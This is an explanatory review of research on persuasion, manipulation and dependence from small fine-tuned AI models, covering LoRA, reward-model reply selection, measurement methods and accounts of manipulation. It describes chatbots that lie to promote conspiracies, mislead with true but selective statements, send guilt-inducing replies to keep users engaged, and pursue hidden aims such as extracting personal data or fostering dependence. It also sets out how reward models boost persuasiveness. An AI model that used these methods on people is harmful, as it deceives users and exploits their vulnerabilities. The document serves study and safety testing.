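# Persuasion, manipulation and dependence from small fine-tuned AI models, and how to test and limit them

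## How small models are adapted, and how their influence is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Chatbots, writing aids and companion apps all run on such models. The best known are frontier models, the most capable at a given date, which a handful of companies run on their own servers. There are also many smaller models that anyone can download, alter and run. Researchers have tested whether these smaller models can change what people believe or choose (persuasion), bypass their judgement through deceit or by exploiting a weakness (manipulation), or keep them wanting to use a system more than its benefits justify (dependence). The results depend heavily on how the model was altered before the test and on what the experimenters counted as an effect.

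### Parameters, compute and open weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it uses to turn input into output. A model with 8 billion parameters is a 16-gigabyte file at the usual two bytes per parameter, and rounding the numbers more coarsely reduces that to about 4 gigabytes. Small models, with up to roughly 15 billion parameters, therefore fit on a single graphics card. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on people in the UK, describes many small open models as "deployable on a laptop".

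Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B (2024) on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 8 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10²³ operations. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version on the same amount of text, using about fifty times as much compute. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues use a rough estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, about 280 times the figure for the 8-billion-parameter model. Under several laws, training compute helps determine which models are subject to extra duties. The developer uses this compute before release, and adapting the model later adds very little to it.

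A model is open-weight if its developer has published the file containing its weights. When a company hosts a model, every message passes through the company's servers, where the company can log it, filter it or close the user's account. The owner of a downloaded copy can run it without this oversight, and the developer cannot recall the copy or find out what happened to it. Any safety training the model received is stored in its weights, so further training can weaken it.

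### Four ways to change what a model does

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a conversation so far, x, with a reply that the developer would like to see, y. Training then adjusts the parameters to make those replies more probable, one token at a time:

maximise Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every token of every chosen reply, and it rises whenever the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The model learns to imitate these replies, so its behavior depends on which examples are chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 9,000 conversations in which a chatbot had greatly changed someone's opinion. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues at Chai Research, a companion-app company, used novels and other literature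 because ordinary dialogue had made their chatbot bland. The formula contains nothing about the person reading in either case. A model trained this way copies the incidental habits of a successful conversation along with whatever made it succeed.

Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory. The usual solution is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes each large table of weights, W₀, and trains only a correction, BA, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. The model then computes with W₀ + BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank (the thin side of B and A) of 8. The full table then holds 16.8 million numbers and the correction 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. On GPT-3 (2020),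 which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores an adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA makes it possible to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. A single base model can also serve a hundred different products, each with its own small add-on file.

Training on user feedback uses people's reactions instead of example replies. Developers usually begin by training a reward model, a second model that scores replies by how well people are likely to receive them. They can then have the chatbot write replies, score them, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers don't have to specify the behaviour they want, and training strengthens whatever earns approval, which may include both good advice and flattery. Irvine and colleagues used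 three reactions recorded in the app: whether the user sent another message, whether they pressed the button for a different reply, and how many stars out of four they gave. Their reward model estimates the probability R(r) that a reply r is "engaging" in one of these senses, given the conversation so far. These reactions indicate use or liking, not whether the conversation benefited the user.

A reward model can also do its work without any change to the chatbot's parameters. In best-of-k selection the app generates k candidate replies, scores each one, and sends the winner:

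r* = argmax R(r), over r₁, …, rₖ

Chai's app chose among four candidate replies from GPT-J (2021), a model with 6 billion parameters, using a scorer about a fiftieth of that size. Hackenburg and colleagues chose among 12 or 20, using a version of GPT-4o (2024), a frontier model at the time, trained to predict belief change. Participants who chatted with a "small" model in this set-up therefore saw replies that a small model wrote and a large one selected. Selection makes the chatbot's rare good replies reach the user more often, but it cannot produce a reply that the chatbot would never have written. Generating k candidates also takes k times the computation of generating one, and adds some delay. When Irvine and colleagues added an artificial one-second delay, conversations became 3 percent shorter.

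The easiest way to adapt a model is with a system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives the model before the user writes anything. It needs no training, works on closed models too, and is usually hidden from the user. The plainest prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues tried was an instruction to "be as persuasive as possible". In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used a subtler prompt, instructing a chatbot to argue against each participant's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.

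Some researchers use steering vectors instead. A steering vector is a direction in the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs). Researchers often find one by comparing text that shows a trait with text that does not. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait in anything the model writes, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

### What the user actually meets

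Imagine a companion app called Wren, which a small firm has built on a downloaded model.

| Part | In Wren | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | An 8-billion-parameter open-weight model | Its developer up to release, then the firm for its own copy |
| Fine-tuning | A LoRA add-on trained on romantic fiction and user ratings | The firm |
| System prompt | House rules, plus a character: a teasing old friend | The firm writes the rules, and often another user writes the character |
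| Reply selection | Four candidates, with a reward model picking the one likeliest to get an answer | The firm |
| Memory | Notes on the user's job, breakup and cat, added to each day's prompt | The firm, and the user if the app allows editing |
| Interface | Notifications, a retry button, suggested openings | The firm, within the app store's rules |

Everything below the first row is the application layer, and the firm is the deployer. The user sees the whole system as Wren. The base model's developer may have tested that model thoroughly and still know nothing about the other five rows, and a company that rents out the graphics cards may know even less.

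The components in the lower rows can matter as much as the model. Velez and colleagues built a full chatbot app for their experiment and expected nearly everyone in the treated group to run into the arguments about basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. The team then added an economics story to the app's daily digest and conversation starters about money to the home page, and within three weeks the share reached 60 percent. They estimate that the same rise would have taken 11 more weeks without these two features. The app also used a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a filter to check whether each mention of basic income sounded natural. If a closing paragraph sounded forced, the app deleted it before the participant saw it.

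### How experimenters measure an effect

The standard way to measure a model's influence is a randomised experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk to a chatbot that tried to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways the researchers didn't measure. The control group shows how much ratings change when people simply answer the same questions twice. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points.

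Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and afterwards the control group averages 51 and the treated group 60. The treated group rose by 10 points, but it would have risen by 1 point without the chatbot, so the effect is 9 percentage points. This is an average change, and everyone may have moved a little or a few people a lot, so it does not mean that 9 people in 100 changed their minds.

Some studies use scales other than 0 to 100. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used a scale of 1 to 7 in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), and Velez and colleagues used a five-point scale. To compare effects across scales, researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the standard deviation of attitudes after the conversation was about 27 on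 a scale of 0 to 100, so the 9 points above become 9 / 27 = 0.33 standard deviations. If people in the sample had agreed more with each other at the start, and the standard deviation had been 18, the same 9 points would have been 0.5 standard deviations. A standardised effect therefore depends on the sample as well as the chatbot. Relative figures also need care, because a chatbot with an effect of 9 points is "50 percent more persuasive" than one with an effect of 6, though the difference is 3 points.

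The same effect can look different depending on how it is reported, as a result from Velez and colleagues illustrates. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes to basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.31 to 0.41. On their five-point scale, this was 0.49 points, or about 12 percent of the scale's full range. When they treated one of the questions as a ballot, counting neutral answers as votes against, the shift was 21 percentage points. The last figure is by far the most striking, partly because a small movement near the middle of the scale can turn a "no" into a "yes".

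### Rated, predicted and measured persuasion

Experiments of this kind are slow and expensive, so many studies measure something easier, such as perceived persuasiveness, which is how convincing people say they find a message. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. But that kind of correlation can mislead anyone choosing between two messages. Readers might rate leaflet A above leaflet B even though B changes more minds. The correlation across people could still be positive, because the readers who rated each leaflet highest could also be the ones whose attitudes changed most. Researchers disagree about how often ratings put messages in the wrong order. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* defends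 the ratings, citing a randomised study by Ma and colleagues in which the anti-vaping advertisements that people had rated more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later.

Using a language model as the judge costs even less, but the evidence that it works is weaker. Anthropic tried it in 2024 and found that the model's scores did not correlate well with human judgements. Newer models have the same problem. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people publicly mark the replies that changed their view. The models had to identify which replies had done so. They were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, and their agreement with the people ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They favoured replies that stayed close to the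 original post, whereas people were persuaded more often by replies with new material.

Different automated tests also produce conflicting rankings. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models, from Llama-3.2-3B (2024) to frontier models of 2026. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two but last on another. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25. Refusals explain part of this disagreement, because a model that refuses a manipulative task scores zero on it. Fine-tuning that only removed refusals could therefore raise a small model's score without making it more persuasive.

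A reward model is also a model that judges persuasion, but its training data can include what happened to real people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one that was trained on whether debtors repaid and whose scores correlated highly with human experts' ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on recorded changes in belief. Because they then tested its choices on new participants against a control group, their figures measure persuasion rather than predict it.

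A change in attitude, even when measured well, does not establish a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour across the persuasion strategies tested. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was among the best ways to shift opinion but the least effective at getting people to act.

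## Persuasion, manipulation and dependence told apart

If an experiment finds that a chatbot moved people by 9 percentage points, that result doesn't show how it did so. The chatbot could have made sound arguments, invented statistics or exploited people's loneliness.

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice through communication. It is rational when it works through reasons the person can inspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds the test that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses the person's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, while coercion takes options away by force.

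Dependence, by contrast, is a condition of the user, who keeps wanting or relying on a system out of proportion to the enjoyment or benefit it gives. Manipulation and dependence need separate evidence, because a manipulative message can have no effect, and a person can come to depend on an app that never manipulated anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion, while *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the two as overlapping. The choice of definition matters little as long as nobody reads "persuasive" in a table of results as "manipulative". Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because they cannot tell from a change in belief which kind of influence caused it.

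### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have proposed rival accounts of manipulation, one based on deception, another on exploiting a weakness and a third on bypassing judgement. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests these accounts against everyday tactics such as guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail.

Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and runs against what its target would want. Robert Noggle broadened the idea in 1996 to cover any attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them, for example by causing a false belief or guilt out of proportion to the offence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) finds deception or trickery at the core of the definitions of manipulation used in medicine, politics and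 law. An account based on trickery fits Iago, who plants false suspicions in Othello. It does not easily cover a teenager who nags for a phone until a parent gives in, since the teenager deceives nobody.

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers the teenager because it counts influence as manipulation if it works by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a similar case in 1986, in which a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him, and the patient, still unconvinced, takes it to keep his goodwill. Rudinow's definition doesn't explain why trickery and pressure both belong under one name. Noggle (2025) answers that both work by inducing a mistake, either a faulty belief or emotion or a choice against one's own better judgement. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), like Rudinow,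 bases its definition on exploited vulnerabilities, but it also requires the influence to be hidden.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that its target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This is the best-known version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives a similar account, describing AI manipulation as a non-transparent subversion of users' deliberation that favours the AI, its designers or a third party. Read literally, "bypass" covers little beyond subliminal advertising, but a looser reading covers every non-rational influence, including a graphic warning about smoking and a smart suit at an interview. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) concludes that the bypassing criterion misses real cases, includes innocent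 ones and is harder to measure than hiddenness.

Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) regards manipulation as a cluster of features, none of them essential. Anne Barnhill (2022) suggests identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. This is good advice for testing chatbots, because a tester can count false claims, appeals to guilt and undisclosed aims without first defining manipulation.

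A tester also has to decide whether failed attempts count. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs in any attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, but before release a developer can observe only the model's behaviour.

### Whether anyone has to intend it

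Wren, the imaginary companion app, sends the one of four candidate replies that its reward model scores as most likely to get an answer. If a hurt tone gets more answers, the app will send replies that sound hurt, even though nobody at the firm asked for them.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. The definition of intent is hard to apply. Under one formal definition the paper reviews, an agent intends an action if, roughly, it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to do better. A program that scores four replies and picks the highest arguably meets all three conditions, yet if that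 reply made a user feel guilty, few people would conclude that the program meant it to.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation without requiring intent. Instead, the system's objective must reward the manipulation, which excludes accidents. Some philosophers have also loosened the intent requirement for people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Marcia Baron thinks wanting someone to do something and being reckless about the means is enough. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators disregard whether their method reveals any reasons to the target. On Klenk's account, Wren manipulates, and the firm shares in the manipulation because it chose a score that ignores users' reasons. Other philosophers keep the intent requirement and call such cases "manipulation-like".

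Klenk's test, which is based on carelessness rather than intent, suits small adapted models best. Manipulation would be almost impossible to prove if the model had to intend it, and requiring intent in the deployer would excuse any firm that never checked its model's effects. An auditor can look for evidence of carelessness by finding out what the model was rewarded for and whether anyone checked the effects of that reward. Whether the firm designed the model to manipulate still affects how much blame it deserves.

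### Hard cases

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o (2024) that had almost no safeguards left. When the team told the model to argue for the theory and allowed it to lie, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100. The model made about 13 checkable claims per conversation, and 26.5 percent of those supporting the theory were false. Participants who heard these arguments rated them more highly than other participants rated arguments against their theories. The people it persuaded were using their judgement, but on partly false claims, so this is manipulation on the deception account but not on a strict reading of "bypassing reason". If the falsehoods had been honest errors, most accounts would treat the conversation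 as persuasion with mistakes in it. A model trained purely to change beliefs falls in between, and Klenk's test classes it as manipulation.

Chatbots can also mislead with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In another experiment, they told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. False claims for the conspiracy fell to 5.9 percent, and belief in it rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, partly because the model sometimes didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did, its effect was 64 percent as large as before. This was deception as Akbulut and colleagues define it, deliberately causing false beliefs, but not under a definition that requires false statements. The test should be whether the omitted facts would have overturned the conclusion, which checking a chatbot's sentences one by one won't reveal. One-sidedness alone isn't enough, because advocates select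 facts too, and even the control group in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments read cards that favoured one option.

The accounts of manipulation divide differently over a guilt-laden reply to a goodbye. Someone tells Wren they are going to bed, and Wren replies that it had thought they were having fun. The reply puts pressure on a weakness, the wish not to hurt anyone. It is also trickery in Noggle's wide sense, because it invites guilt over something that isn't wrong. Only the hidden-influence account is hard to apply, because people usually notice a guilt trip. They are less likely to know that the app chose the reply because it keeps people typing, so philosophers who require only that the manipulator's purpose be hidden can still call it manipulation. If the user stays for three more messages, the firm has gained engagement, but the user isn't yet dependent.

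Sympathy meant to draw out personal details is manipulation on all three accounts, because the user has a false idea of why the app is asking, distress makes them talk, and the purpose is hidden. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o secret aims of this kind, including extracting data and fostering dependence, in conversations about everyday problems. The conversation alone can't prove manipulation, since the same kind question is innocent in an app that has no use for the answer. A tester therefore needs the system prompt, the reward and a record of where the data goes. Rating the user's opinions before and after the conversation would not detect the harm, because the user may disclose a great deal without changing their mind.

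### Liking, wanting and frequent use

A person might talk to Wren every evening to practise Spanish, enjoy it and improve. This is heavy engagement without manipulation or dependence. A distinction from research on addiction explains why.

Liking is the pleasure something gives, and wanting is the motivation to pursue it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that the two rely on different brain mechanisms. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions never sought food, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating dopamine systems made rats pursue food harder without enjoying it more. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use sensitises the wanting system of vulnerable people, so wanting outgrows liking even if liking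 doesn't fall. In one ten-year study, people who developed alcohol use disorder increasingly wanted alcohol, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

Counting hours or visits cannot reveal a gap between wanting and liking. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) put everyone in their four-week trial on the same schedule of weekday conversations. Even so, 45.2 percent came to like and want the chatbot more, while 23.0 percent wanted it more and liked it less. Applying this distinction from addiction research to chatbots has limits. For Robinson and Berridge, wanting is a pull triggered by cues, sometimes unconsciously, but Kirk and colleagues measured it as sadness when conversations ended. Robinson and Berridge now extend their theory to gambling and binge eating, but their evidence doesn't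 cover chatbots.

Sadness at losing something is not enough to show dependence either. A person would be upset to lose a hearing aid and relies on it all day, but that reliance matches the benefit. To establish dependence, researchers need to measure wanting, liking and benefit repeatedly and compare users with similar people who have no such app. Users' own reports of benefit are not sufficient evidence. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, argue that long use can reshape someone's emotional responses while those responses still feel like their own. Researchers can partly check the reports by measuring sleep and time spent with friends.

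### The argument in four premises

Those who build and host applications with small adapted models should test for influence themselves, because nobody earlier in the supply chain will do it for them. This conclusion rests on four premises, and evidence could refute any of them.

1. Adapted small models can influence people about as much as frontier models. To test this, researchers could adapt a small model and a current frontier model in the same way and assign people to one or the other at random. If the frontier model reliably moved people further, by more than a margin fixed in advance (say 2 percentage points), the premise would be false. A small model that only matches the frontier models of two years earlier supports a weaker claim, about delay. Persuasion, manipulation and dependence each need their own comparison, since equal effects on political opinion reveal nothing about guilt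 trips or attachment.

2. The effect matters in ordinary life. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives reasons for doubt. Chatbots in one experiment were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, but the donations were fractions of a pound, and Linch sees far less influence in the world than such results suggest. Costello and colleagues found a gap of their own: arguing for a conspiracy moved private belief about as much as arguing against it, but had much less effect on what people were willing to post. Field trials that found no lasting change in votes, spending or wellbeing among people free to ignore the chatbot would refute the premise. They would have to include vulnerable users, because an average near zero can conceal serious harm to a few.

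3. Frontier oversight, meaning the laws, company policies and outside evaluations aimed at the most capable or most compute-intensive models, does not reach small ones. Documents could refute this: a frontier law whose threshold an 8-billion-parameter model crosses, or an evaluation programme that routinely tests altered copies. The premise could also be true and unimportant. If authorities actively enforced general consumer law against apps like Wren, the size of the model would hardly matter.

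4. Practices at the application layer could detect and limit the influence. The record on detection is poor so far. Across nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro (2025) with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success. Shen and colleagues ran four automated methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on conversations with 1,035 people, and the scores did not track how far beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. If tests went on failing to separate harmful versions of an app from harmless ones, the claim about detection would fall. The accuracy instruction that Costello and colleagues tried is evidence that limits can work, and it would count for little if the effect wore off in long conversations or after further fine-tuning. Even a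 reliable limit binds only deployers who are willing or obliged to use it, and a propagandist with a downloaded model can simply leave the instruction out.

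## Persuasion: what training, prompting and size each contribute

Before the 19-model study, some of the same researchers tested how a model's size affects the persuasiveness of its written messages. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin, Paul Röttger and colleagues, describes a randomised experiment with 25,982 people. It tested 720 messages on ten US political issues, 30 from each of 24 models. Persuasiveness rose with size, but with sharply diminishing returns. The frontier models of the time were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

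Much of the link between size and persuasiveness came from small models failing to write coherent messages that stayed on topic. When the team adjusted for this, the link shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Models had to be large enough to write a competent one-page argument, but further size added little.

Model size might matter more for persuasion in a conversation than in a single written message, because the model has to follow what the other person says and answer unforeseen objections.

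### Nineteen models in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They recruited 42,357 UK adults online, some of whom took part more than once, so the total is given as 76,977 participants. In the political conversations, people discussed one of 707 positions with a chatbot, for example that the country should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them without revealing that goal. A control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats or working from home. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but the political conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

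Conversation persuaded people more than a written message did, at least at first. In the first experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) moved people by 8.8 percentage points, and a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.1. A month later, the effect of the conversation had fallen to 3.2 points and that of the message to 3.0. Both later estimates have wide intervals, but there is no sign that the advantage of conversation lasted.

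To isolate size, the team took ten open-weight models and gave them all the same light training on 100,000 ordinary, non-political conversations. These are the results for seven of them in the first experiment:

| Model (all 2024) | Training compute, in 10²¹ operations | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 58 | 3.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 168 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 720 | 5.2 |
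| Qwen1.5-32B | 768 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6,300 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 36,450 | 8.7 |

The line that the team fitted to the uniformly trained models is roughly

effect = 0.4 + 1.83 × log₁₀(C)

where C is training compute in the units of the table. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 1.8 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 2.3. The line predicts 8.8 points for the largest model, close to the 8.7 observed. It does less well in the middle of the table. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-32B used almost the same compute, because Meta trained its smaller model on far more text, yet the 32-billion-parameter model moved people by two points more. Compute may thus be an imperfect measure of the kind of size that matters here.

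The relationship between compute and persuasion was also weaker among models that had kept their developers' own chat training. For those models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of only 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9). GPT-3.5 (2022) moved people by 8.4 points, about as much as GPT-4o did in the same experiment, with an estimated fifteenth of the compute.

Developers train their models differently and keep most of the details secret, which can hide an effect of size. Differences in training can also matter more than size. Qwen1.5-72B moved people by 6.3 points after the researchers' uniform training, while the version Alibaba, its developer, had trained for chat moved them by 8.7 points. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points across all conditions of the third experiment. By comparison, the researchers projected from all the models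 that using a hundred times the compute of early 2025 frontier models would add 3.2 points.

### Training a model to pick the persuasive reply

Those differences came from training that developers had done for other purposes. In the second experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B specifically to persuade, using two methods. The more successful method used a reward model.

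1. They collected 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with each participant's opinion before and after.
2. They cut every conversation at every turn. A five-turn conversation yielded five examples, the first containing only the opening exchange and the last containing everything.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation afterwards. These extra tasks served only to stop the model from memorising quirks of the data.
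4. In the new experiment, the reward model chose the best of 12 candidate replies each time a participant sent a message. In the third experiment, which used closed models, it chose among 20.

A little statistics shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that the persuasiveness of the candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the reward model's scores correlate with true persuasiveness at ρ. The chosen reply then beats an average one by

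ρ × σ × mₖ

where mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 candidates to 20 costs two-thirds more computation and raises the gain by only 15 percent. A better judge (a higher ρ) or more varied candidates (a higher σ) would help more. Hackenburg and colleagues make a related point about their own set-up. All the candidates came from the same prompt, which limited their variety, so they regard their result as a lower bound.

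The other method was supervised fine-tuning on successful conversations. The researchers discarded the weakest models' conversations and used the rest to predict each person's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and their background. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people's opinions moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained the two Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of them.

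| Training for persuasion | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

On average across the two models, the reward model added 2.3 points (interval 1.9 to 2.8). Supervised fine-tuning added 0.3 (−0.2 to 0.7), so its true effect could be zero. For the small model, the reward model added 3.0 points to a base of 5.9, which is where the abstract gets its claim that training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%".

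Imitation most likely did so little, even though both methods drew on the same kind of data, because that data was noisy. Someone whose view shifts much more than expected may have met an unusually good argument, or may be easy to persuade or have clicked carelessly. A collection of such conversations therefore includes many in which the chatbot did nothing special. Imitation also uses only these successes, while the reward model learned from the failures too and so could pick up what distinguished the two. With tens of thousands of conversations, much of the noise averages out for the reward model.

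The reward model helped much less with models that already had their developers' chat training. The average gain for these models was 0.6 points, with no gain in the second experiment and 0.8 points in the third. The researchers suspect that these models write more uniform replies, which means a smaller σ in the formula above. If they are right, the method narrows the gap between weak and strong models, because it helps most when a model's replies are uneven.

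With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.0 points (8.1 to 9.9). The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, without it, scored 8.5 in the same experiment and 8.6 in the next. These figures leave out people who quit before giving a final opinion. Counting them as unmoved changes little. The reward model then raises the small model's score from 5.7 points to 8.6, compared with about 8.4 for GPT-4o. By that time, the August 2024 version was no longer the most persuasive model available, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8. A much larger model had also chosen the small model's replies.

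### What the gain is worth in compute

The fitted line makes it possible to express the reward model's gain as an amount of training compute. The main table of Hackenburg and colleagues puts GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 51 times the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. The logarithm of 51 is 1.71, so on the fitted line GPT-4o should have an advantage of

1.71 × 1.83 = 3.1 points

The reward model gave the small model 3.0 points and the two open models 2.3 on average. To gain as much from size alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by

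10^(2.3 / 1.83) ≈ 18 to 10^(3.0 / 1.83) ≈ 44

Choosing among a dozen replies thus achieved roughly what 18 to 44 times as much training compute would have. The deployer instead has to generate 12 times as much text in every conversation and pay for the judge. That is affordable for someone running a few thousand conversations but expensive for an app with millions of users.

The range of 18 to 44 understates the uncertainty. Allowing for the slope's 95 percent interval widens it to between 11 and 130. The figure used for GPT-4o's compute is also a guess by outsiders, and a table in the same paper's supplement gives one four times as high. With the higher figure, the line predicts an advantage of 4.2 points for GPT-4o, well above the 2.6 that the researchers observed before adding the reward model.

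The gain from each tenfold increase in compute may not be constant. Llama-3.1-405B used about 51 times the compute of Llama-3.1-8B and received the same basic training. It led by 3.5 points in the first experiment, on ten issues, but by only 1.7 in the second, on nearly 700. Those leads equal 2.0 and 1.0 points per tenfold increase. At the lower rate, a gain of 2.3 points would take a 200-fold increase in compute. The calculation therefore supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For models of this generation, one low-compute adaptation had at least the effect of a tenfold increase in training compute.

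### Prompts and the number of claims

Improving the prompt takes even fewer resources than training a reward model. In all three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned each conversation to one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each told it to use a particular technique that people use on one another, and the last described all six and let the model choose. The effects below are averaged over the experiments and relative to the basic prompt, and the numbers of claims come from the third experiment.

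| Prompt | Effect relative to the basic prompt | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information: lead with facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among all the techniques | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate: many arguments and rebuttals | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that others agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Basic | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
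| Deep canvassing: listen first, argue later | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The information prompt raised the average effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with the basic prompt. Deep canvassing did worst, although it has a good record among human campaigners. It may work less well for a model because people know the sympathetic listener is software, and someone who chats for nine minutes may leave before the arguments begin.

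Hackenburg and colleagues think the quantity of information explains much of this. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness among all their conditions, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own training. The pattern also held when they used participants' reports of whether they had learned a lot instead of the number of claims.

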